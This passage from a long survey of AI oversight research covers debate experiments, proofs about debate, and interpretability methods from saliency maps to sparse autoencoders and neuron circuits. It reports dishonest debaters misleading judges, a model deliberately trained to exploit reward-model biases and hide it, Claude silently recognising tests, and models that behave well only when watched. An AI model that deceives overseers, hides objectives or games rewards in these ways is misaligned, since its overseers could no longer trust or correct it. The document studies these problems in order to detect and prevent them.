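*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the new design. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which software had checked against the text. They could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked, though continuing slightly lowered their score. Most of the debaters belonged to the university's debate team.

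Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate lost its advantage, partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

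A few months later, language models had become good enough debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
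| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. This is the most encouraging result for the 2018 proposal, because training a system to win debates would also make it more persuasive.

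These gains don't contradict the earlier failures. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the text and good quotations, while Michael, Khan and their colleagues tested whether a judge without the text does better with a debate than with an unreliable adviser. It is also unclear how much the arguments contributed to the gains. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that in one of Khan and colleagues' tests the judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, which matches Parrish and colleagues' finding. An opponent may help mainly by making sure the judge sees the evidence for both sides.

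Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Their judges were language models, most weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When only the debaters could see a text, debate also beat letting the judge guess, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the text worked better still.

Debate helped little when the judge had the same information as the debaters and their only advantage was greater capability. GPT-3.5 did slightly better judging debates than answering alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and the small model Gemma 7B did worse. The researchers also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

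On these harder questions, debate's one clear advantage was in catching wrong answers. When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, judges tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges rejected its wrong choices much more often, although they also rejected more of its right ones. Catching wrong answers matters more for training, because a judge who always agrees with a system rewards its existing mistakes.

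Unlike these experiments, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters through debate, and judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. In one comparison, debates lasted a single turn and neither side could reply. Models trained to beat an opponent still helped judges more than models trained as lone advisers, which suggests that competition during training had improved the arguments themselves.

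### New rules for debaters with limited computing power

Theorists meanwhile tried to remove the unrealistic assumption about unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater needs only moderately more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited power. In the simplest version:

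1. Alice writes out every step of the work that leads to the answer.
2. Bob reads it and names one step that is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

The judge makes a fixed number of checks, however long the work is. This rules out the trick with RSA-2048, because a debater who claims that the number has no prime factor below X would have to write out the whole search, which is far too long. If Alice can write out an argument, Bob can find any error in it by reading.

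People don't always agree about a step, so in another version Alice predicts their judgement. Suppose the task is to review studies of caffeine and learning, and Alice excludes one study, estimating a 75% chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings stays small only if slight errors in such estimates can't change the final answer much.

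The theorem assumes that both debaters can predict human judgement accurately and that people's judgements, though variable, are not systematically wrong. It also requires an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this last condition is restrictive because reasoning that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when written in steps a person can judge. Breaking the reasoning into smaller questions and exploring only some of them avoids the length, but it makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

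In 2025 the same three researchers introduced *prover-estimator debate* to deal with this. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick an estimate that is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In the earlier example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't show that any estimate is badly wrong. If the steps are independent, Bob's estimates leave only a 37% chance that all the steps are true, and the dishonest argument fails.

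But Bob could say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps, and each estimate would be wrong by only 0.1 percentage points. The proof therefore assumes that honest answers have *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences. Barnes and Christiano had already said that judges could trust such arguments. The new rules make it possible to use them without finding every flaw, but they don't show that the important questions have stable arguments.

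*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) strengthens the guarantee in another way. Its rules are meant to make honesty a dominant strategy, as in the original theory, so that honesty is the best choice whatever the opponent does. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead extends methods for checking a single system, with no opponent, to some computations that consult human judgement.

### Human and AI judges in 2026

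The newest experiments suggest that the benefit of debate depends heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. People corrected their judgements through debate, but results for AI judges varied. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The results for AI judges matter because people are too slow to judge every debate in training, and the 2018 proposal expected AI models to judge most of them.

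Another experiment bears on the claim that lies are harder to defend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how well language models persuade people in conversation without an opponent. Truth and falsehood were equally persuasive to people who were unsure of the answer, and falsehood was less persuasive only to people already confident of the truth. Truth also had a smaller advantage when language models did the persuading than when people did, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general. Unsure listeners don't detect lies well by themselves, which is a reason to add an opponent, but any advantage for honesty then has to come from the opponent's replies and the evidence.

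*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can establish a true claim while its framing leads the judge to misinterpret the evidence. A guarantee that the claim is true therefore doesn't make the whole interaction safe.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves, limited only by the AI's ability. Researchers have since revived a narrower hope. There is now good evidence that an unreliable adviser is safer to consult when an opponent argues against it, especially if the judge can verify quotations. There are also proofs for arguments that people could check in full or that survive small errors. The evidence is much weaker for questions where the debaters reason better than the judge, which is where the original proposal would matter most. Most of the debaters in these experiments had also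 had training that encourages honesty, and a system that had learned to deceive might argue for the wrong answer much more skilfully.

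## Neural networks as black boxes: interpretability doubted twice, 2016 to 2026

In a debate, the judge sees only what the AI systems write. Interpretability researchers instead look inside a trained network to find out how and why it produces its outputs. They can read every weight and record every *activation*, the number a unit produces for a given input. But these numbers come without labels, which is why people call neural networks black boxes.

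Critics have doubted the whole field of interpretability twice. Between 2016 and 2019, they argued that researchers had not defined what they were looking for and that some popular methods revealed little about the network. A new method then revived the field, and from 2023 critics asked whether any of this work made AI safer.

### What counts as an explanation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton (not the Lipton who criticised program verification) complained that researchers often called a model interpretable without saying in what sense. The paper repeats an example of why people want to see inside a model. A program learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the program to decide who needed urgent care,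 asthma patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. More tests on the same kind of data would not have revealed the problem.

Zachary Lipton separated two goals that people confused. *Transparency* means understanding how a model works. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could carry out its whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time. By that standard, a huge list of simple rules may be less transparent than a small neural network. A *post-hoc explanation* is a text or picture extracted from a finished model, and it may be useful without showing how the model works. It may also mislead, because a method tuned until people find its explanations satisfying can produce plausible falsehoods, much as talk of "leadership" has disguised discrimination in college admissions.

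This was a demand for definitions and evidence, and it left open whether interpretability could succeed. Two years later, an experiment on one popular kind of post-hoc explanation produced a more damaging result.

### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score for a label such as "bird". Researchers often judged these maps by eye, and a map that outlined the bird looked right.

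Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspected that a map could outline the bird without depending on what the network had learned. They tested this as follows:

1. Take a trained network and make a saliency map for one image.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
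4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Random weights contain nothing that the network learned, so a map that explains its learning should change a great deal.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of a small change in each pixel | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | The map hardly changes |
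| Gradient times input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value | The outline stays visible, but positive and negative values get scrambled |

The last result occurs because every background pixel in a picture of a white digit on a black background has the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are. The digit's shape is therefore visible even if the network has learned nothing about digits.

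In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising. On new images it did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using a neural network, and its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps.

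These tests are strong evidence against judging explanations by eye, but not against every saliency map, since the plain gradient passed. Even the failures depended partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used artificial pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, by contrast, highlighting the bird's outline looks plausible whatever the network has learned.

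### Rudin's case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin of Duke University (2018) argued that courts and hospitals should drop post-hoc explanations altogether and use models simple enough to understand directly. She mainly objected to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary, while one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about the black box in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which.

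An imitation can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. American courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin objected that age and criminal record are correlated with race, so the simple model could depend on race even if COMPAS did not.

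Rudin called it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, pointing out that a model with three rules, about age and number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. This is convincing for data that comes as a table of meaningful facts. Rudin was more cautious about images, where deep networks had a large advantage and it was harder even to define an interpretable model. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can hold a conversation, so the advice to use interpretable models offers little to someone who has to check a language model.

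Rudin's argument about imitations applies to a simplified copy of a whole network, but researchers could instead try to describe a small part of the network accurately.

### Circuits

For *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the neurons and connections of InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They looked for *features*, properties of the input that the network represents, and for *circuits*, small groups of features together with the weights that connect them.

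One family of neurons responds to curves, with each neuron responding most strongly to a different angle. Each receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. When the researchers plotted the connecting weights as an image, the positive ones formed the curve that the neuron detects. To check that they had understood the circuit, they set all its weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

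Researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied this approach to language models, which read text as *tokens*, meaning words or pieces of words. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a circuit that continues repeated patterns. It consists of two *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The circuit predicts "sat" in three steps:

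1. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" now carries a record of "cat".
2. At the final "cat", the second head finds the earlier token whose record matches, which is "sat".
3. The second head copies "sat" forward, which makes the model more likely to output it next.

The second head is called an *induction head*. It needs the output of the first head, so the researchers found induction heads in models with two layers but not in models with one. To identify them, they gave a model a random string of tokens twice. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict random tokens, so a head that raises the probability of the correct next token must be using the repetition.

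Olsson and colleagues then asked whether induction heads explain why language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts. They studied 34 models during training and found that most of this ability appeared in one short period, just as the heads formed. When they changed a model's design in a way that shifted when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational, and the researchers described their case as preliminary.

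Unlike the saliency methods that had failed in 2018, circuit analysis made claims that an experiment could prove wrong. A claim about a circuit concerns particular weights and implies what will happen if someone edits them. No one knows the correct saliency map for a photograph, so there is nothing to compare a map with. Circuits also could not persist through the randomisation test, because random weights would destroy them. But the new claims were much smaller. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers would eventually combine them into statements about a whole network's behaviour, which is what users of saliency maps had wanted.

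Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits hard to interpret. By 2023 a popular answer was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

### Segerie asks what interpretability is for

As interpretability grew, it attracted a large share of the people entering AI safety. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 final projects were about it, according to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie argued that most of the proposed ways for this research to reduce danger would not work, but admitted to deliberately overstating the claims to start a discussion. Segerie still wanted some people to work on interpretability.

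One proposal was to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. Segerie replied that features are not dangerous by themselves. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a system that recognises weapons in order to report them. Abilities such as hacking or manipulation come from many harmless features working together.

Another hope was that interpretability could catch a model that behaves well only while people are watching. Segerie cited the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who pointed out that such a model need not contain any plan to deceive. Just as a factory robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so. Inspecting the model would then reveal nothing, even though it might still act badly when the chance came.

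Segerie's most general objection was that simpler methods usually do the same job better. For example, researchers had noticed the sudden improvement in language models by measuring their performance, and only afterwards used induction heads to explain it. To detect deception, Segerie preferred testing models with cleverly chosen prompts and reading the reasoning they write out before answering.

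Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed in a comment on Segerie's essay, arguing that scientific breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* adds that such a sweeping critique has to show that interpretability fails to help in the vast majority of plausible futures, so one plausible route to safety is enough to answer it. These are good reasons not to abandon the field, but they don't help decide how many researchers it needs. They also don't answer the objection about simpler methods, which only a comparison could settle.

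### DeepMind compares SAEs with a simple baseline

In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published such a comparison. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They tested SAEs on detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user adds a "jailbreak", text designed to get round the model's safety training.

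The researchers used activations from one layer of Gemma 2, a DeepMind language model with 9 billion weights. They compared a baseline *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, with a method that used only a few features from an SAE. They trained both on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 from different sources, which included jailbreaks absent from the training prompts. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters.

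The researchers expected the SAE probe to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. They thought a probe with access to every activation might learn accidental patterns in its training data, while one restricted to a few meaningful features would have to learn the real concept. Instead, the linear probe did better. It scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and the similar ones, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, meaning it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of harmful and harmless unfamiliar prompts 99.9% of the time. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts properly. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

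One reason is that the SAE loses information when it rewrites the activations. A linear probe that used the rewritten activations scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one that used the originals, but less than 0.002 lower on familiar ones.

The SAE helped in one way, by showing the researchers that all the harmful prompts in their data were instructions, never questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. They corrected the data before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

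Smith and colleagues did not think one failure should decide the matter, since "harmful intent", for instance, may be too vague to reduce to a few features. But other groups had reported similar disappointments. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reported that promising results had repeatedly misled its researchers, and that the advantage of SAEs disappeared each time they found a strong baseline. The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic SAE research and guessed that the field was investing too much in it. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further that year and called the whole mechanistic programme misguided.

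Later evidence supported the doubts about SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

The DeepMind result supports Segerie's suspicion about elaborate methods, but it also counts against the view that researchers should leave a model's internals alone. The linear probe uses those internals, and it detects harmful intent almost perfectly, with little computation and without anyone having to understand how the model represents that intent.

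### Searching for a hidden objective

A better answer to Segerie would be a case in which interpretability found something dangerous. Anthropic had set up an artificial case in March 2025, when teams tried to discover the hidden objective of a model that researchers had trained to have one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model was trained. It first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of the reward models used in RLHF. The documents listed 52 things that reward models supposedly overrate, such as chocolate in recipes, or underrate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

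An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom. To win, the auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting known errors in reward models. Auditors had done this with the help of SAEs, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, their success depended on access to the training data. The SAEs may have helped mainly by letting auditors search for the documents that revealed the behavior. Automated auditors failed when they used an SAE whose own training data left those documents out.

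The natural language autoencoder (NLA) was Anthropic's attempt to do without the documents. It uses two more copies of the language model:

1. The first copy receives the activations at one point in a text, as a list of numbers h, and writes a short description of them.
2. The second copy receives only the description and produces its own list, ĥ, as close to h as it can.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make ĥ closer to h.

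The measure of success is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where m is the average activation and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training the first copy on summaries written by another model. Some early runs without this step drifted into garbled text.

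Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded in less than 3%. The gain is real but modest, and the researchers had changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. When the auditor could search the collection that contained the invented documents, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

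Anthropic also used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and sometimes before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Segerie had found this kind of practical success missing in 2023.

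An inspector who relied on Segerie's advice to read a model's written reasoning would have missed most of the signs in the NLA's descriptions that Claude had recognised a test. In a test of whether Claude would destroy files while programming, these signs appeared in 16% of cases, although Claude never wrote that it had recognised the test. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. These percentages are not exact, but they rose and fell as the researchers expected when they made the tests more or less realistic.

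The weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions can contain invented claims. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. Readers can check a claim like this against the text, but they can't directly check a claim about what the model was planning. Zachary Lipton described this danger in 2016. To guard against it, Anthropic's researchers trust themes that recur over several tokens more than single details, and they look for independent evidence.

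Some of that evidence comes from experiments on the model itself, a kind of check that no one could have run on a saliency map that ignored the network. When Claude was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the NLA's description to a mouse, turned the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's own activations. The couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

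Hubinger's point about the factory robot still applies to NLAs, because a description of present activations can't reveal a plan the model hasn't formed yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may hold some information in a form it can't put into words. A reassuring description is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, though an alarming one gives auditors something to investigate. NLAs also take too much compute to run on every token of a long conversation.

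### Which aims DeepMind gave up

Smith and colleagues distinguished an ambitious aim from a pragmatic one. The ambitious aim is to find the true set of concepts a model uses and work out from them how it operates. They concluded that sparse autoencoders were far from achieving this, and doubted whether a single true set exists. The pragmatic aim is to understand a model approximately, but well enough for a particular job, such as tracing a strange failure or detecting deception. The team turned to studying how training changes a model, models deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason before they answer.

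DeepMind's team later made the general case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which proposed measuring progress by results on safety-relevant tasks. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly propose judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. Both proposals amount to Zachary Lipton's earlier request that researchers name a goal and show they have met it.

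Some researchers think this concedes too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field that has to beat simple baselines will keep methods that raise the score and drop those that produce understanding. It calls NLAs a failure because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and because the descriptions may be invented. The second criticism is too harsh, since NLAs helped find faulty training data. The first is accurate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say much the same about their own method.

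DeepMind set aside the aim of explaining almost completely how a model works, and that loss matters most for proving that a model is safe. Approximate tools can find problems, and several have. But to show that a model has no hidden objective, researchers would need something close to a complete explanation.

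## Single neurons as the unit of explanation, 2020 to 2026

Neurons are the individual units of a network, so they were the obvious thing to study first. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 had shown that some neurons have a clear meaning, but others seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers came to think that they could not interpret neurons directly, and between 2020 and 2023 much of the field moved to studying features learned by a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder. In 2026, researchers at three organisations reported that neurons are much easier to understand than earlier work had suggested. They included Nick Cammarata, who had helped to find the original evidence against neurons.

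### A neuron for cats and cars

The most famous difficult case is neuron 4e:55, in a late layer of InceptionV1, which responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Nobody can tell from the activation of 4e:55 alone whether a picture contains a cat or a car, and a circuit that includes the neuron is just as ambiguous. Language models seemed to have the same problem. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests.

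Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had described a second puzzle in *Zoom In*. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer appeared to spread its signal over several neurons that otherwise detected dogs, mixing features the network had already separated. The researchers thought this saved space and that later neurons could recover the car signal.

### Three features in two numbers

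This explanation became the *superposition* hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks small enough to understand completely. Such a network squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

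W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared differences between x and x′, with differences in the more important features counting more.

Suppose there are three features and room for only two numbers. The columns of W can be three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With the offsets at zero, the network produces these results:

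| Active features | Stored numbers h | Wᵀh | Result after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Third | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers any single feature perfectly, because the overlap between arrows produces only negative numbers, which ReLU sets to zero. When two features are active at once, each comes out at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel completely. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are rarely active. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases where any is active.

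Someone who studied the two stored numbers separately would find both polysemantic. The first is positive for one feature and negative for the other two, while the second ignores one feature and gives opposite signs to the others. The mixture has no deeper meaning, since any three features that rarely coincide could share the space this way. With hundreds or thousands of stored numbers instead of two, a huge set of arrows can be almost at right angles to each other and so interfere very little.

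*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A network with two neurons can represent two features without superposition, but both neurons are polysemantic if one encodes the sum of the features and the other encodes their difference. This distinction became important in 2026, when some researchers concluded that a network could have superposition in one place and readable neurons in another.

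### Sparse autoencoders and the scores of 2023

If features really do overlap in this way, reading neurons one by one is hopeless, and researchers first have to separate the features. An SAE does this in two steps. It turns the activations x into a longer list of feature values f, then rebuilds the activations from f:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − c) + d)

x̂ = W₂f + c

Training adjusts the tables W₁ and W₂ and the offsets c and d. In a common version, it minimises

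‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. In the small example above, an SAE with three features would receive only the two stored numbers. If the columns of W₂ and the rows of W₁ match the three arrows and the offsets are zero, the input (−0.5, 0.87) gives f = (0, 1, 0), so the SAE has recovered the second feature.

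A sparse autoencoder finds a dictionary that reconstructs the network's activations using only a few entries at a time. Researchers hope that these entries match the network's own concepts, but the training does not test whether they do. One concept may also split into several entries when the dictionary gets larger.

Two results from 2023 seemed to strongly support this detour. Cammarata recalls both in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used one language model to describe another's neurons and to predict their activations from those descriptions. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

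The toy networks showed that superposition can happen, and the scores showed that people and programs had failed to explain most neurons in particular models. Nobody had proved that neurons were unreadable, but together these results led many researchers to study SAE features instead. That remained the usual practice even after DeepMind's disappointing tests of SAEs in 2025.

### Circuits of about 200 neurons

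The 2026 results depend on how neurons work in current language models. Attention heads move information between tokens, while blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), after Rosenblatt's machine, process each token separately. The neurons are in the MLPs. Each token also has a *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that every component reads from and adds to. In many current models, a neuron does the following:

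1. It computes two weighted sums of the numbers x in the residual stream, g·x and u·x.
2. It multiplies them to get its activation, a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x). The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large, so the first sum works as a gate.
3. It adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to this neuron.

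A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so it can push the residual stream in the direction of w or in the opposite direction. Researchers call these the neuron's two *poles*.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for one piece of behaviour. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B a standard grammar test. Given "The athlete that the managers like", the model should continue with "does" rather than "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. The measure m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.

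To find the important neurons, the researchers paired each sentence with a version that calls for the other verb, such as "The athletes that the managers like". A neuron's importance is

(change in its activation between the two sentences) × (effect on m of a small change in its activation)

They kept the neurons with the highest scores as the circuit. They then replaced the activations of everything outside it with average values, which removes any information about the particular sentence, and calculated

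faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" here means that every activation has its average value. If the whole model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, the circuit alone 3.6 points above and the fully averaged model 0, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, *completeness*, averages out the circuit and keeps the rest. It should be close to 0, since the rest of the model shouldn't be able to produce the answer without a good circuit.

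About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures, which made the neuron circuits as small as those built from SAE features. Arora and colleagues traced the earlier disadvantage of neurons to two choices. Previous researchers had compared SAE features with the numbers in an MLP's output, each of which is a sum over all the neurons in the block. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap came from the method of estimating importance, which was noisy in deep models. The new method treats the model as approximately linear around each sentence and needs one backward pass instead of ten.

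The grammar test shows that a small circuit of neurons controls the choice of verb, but a person might still be unable to say what each neuron does. A second experiment went further and identified small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps in a task. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, which requires working out the state first. Changing the activations of those neurons changed the answer.

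This did not immediately change the general view. In April, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) still treated neurons as mixtures that needed separating. Its method starts from the observation that a neuron with one clear meaning gives extreme scores to a few words in the model's vocabulary and low scores to the rest, and looks for parts of a neuron's weights with this property. In August, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) described neurons as polysemantic without arguing for the claim.

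### InceptionV1 again

Cammarata's essay drew a much bigger reaction. In it, he argues that he and others had misread the canonical examples, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools.

In the new interpretation, the neuron for cats and cars detects V shapes. The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists other things that activate it, including flames, the pointed faces of foxes, and jets of water from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels push its activation in the negative direction.

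Part of the earlier mistake came from feature visualisation, in which software adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs included a great many cats and dogs, so the software took the shortcut of adding whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata's team constrained the software to follow the activations that real photographs produce and examined what suppresses each neuron as well as what excites it.

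According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has two matching sides. The team traced signals through the circuit and removed parts of it, and found that car signals later flow to car circuits and dog signals to dog circuits. This is stronger evidence than a new description of some pictures. If the network had stored the car signal in the dog neurons, later neurons would have to read that particular combination to recover it, and Cammarata reports that none do. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure expected of superposition.

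Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller networks covered wider categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car.

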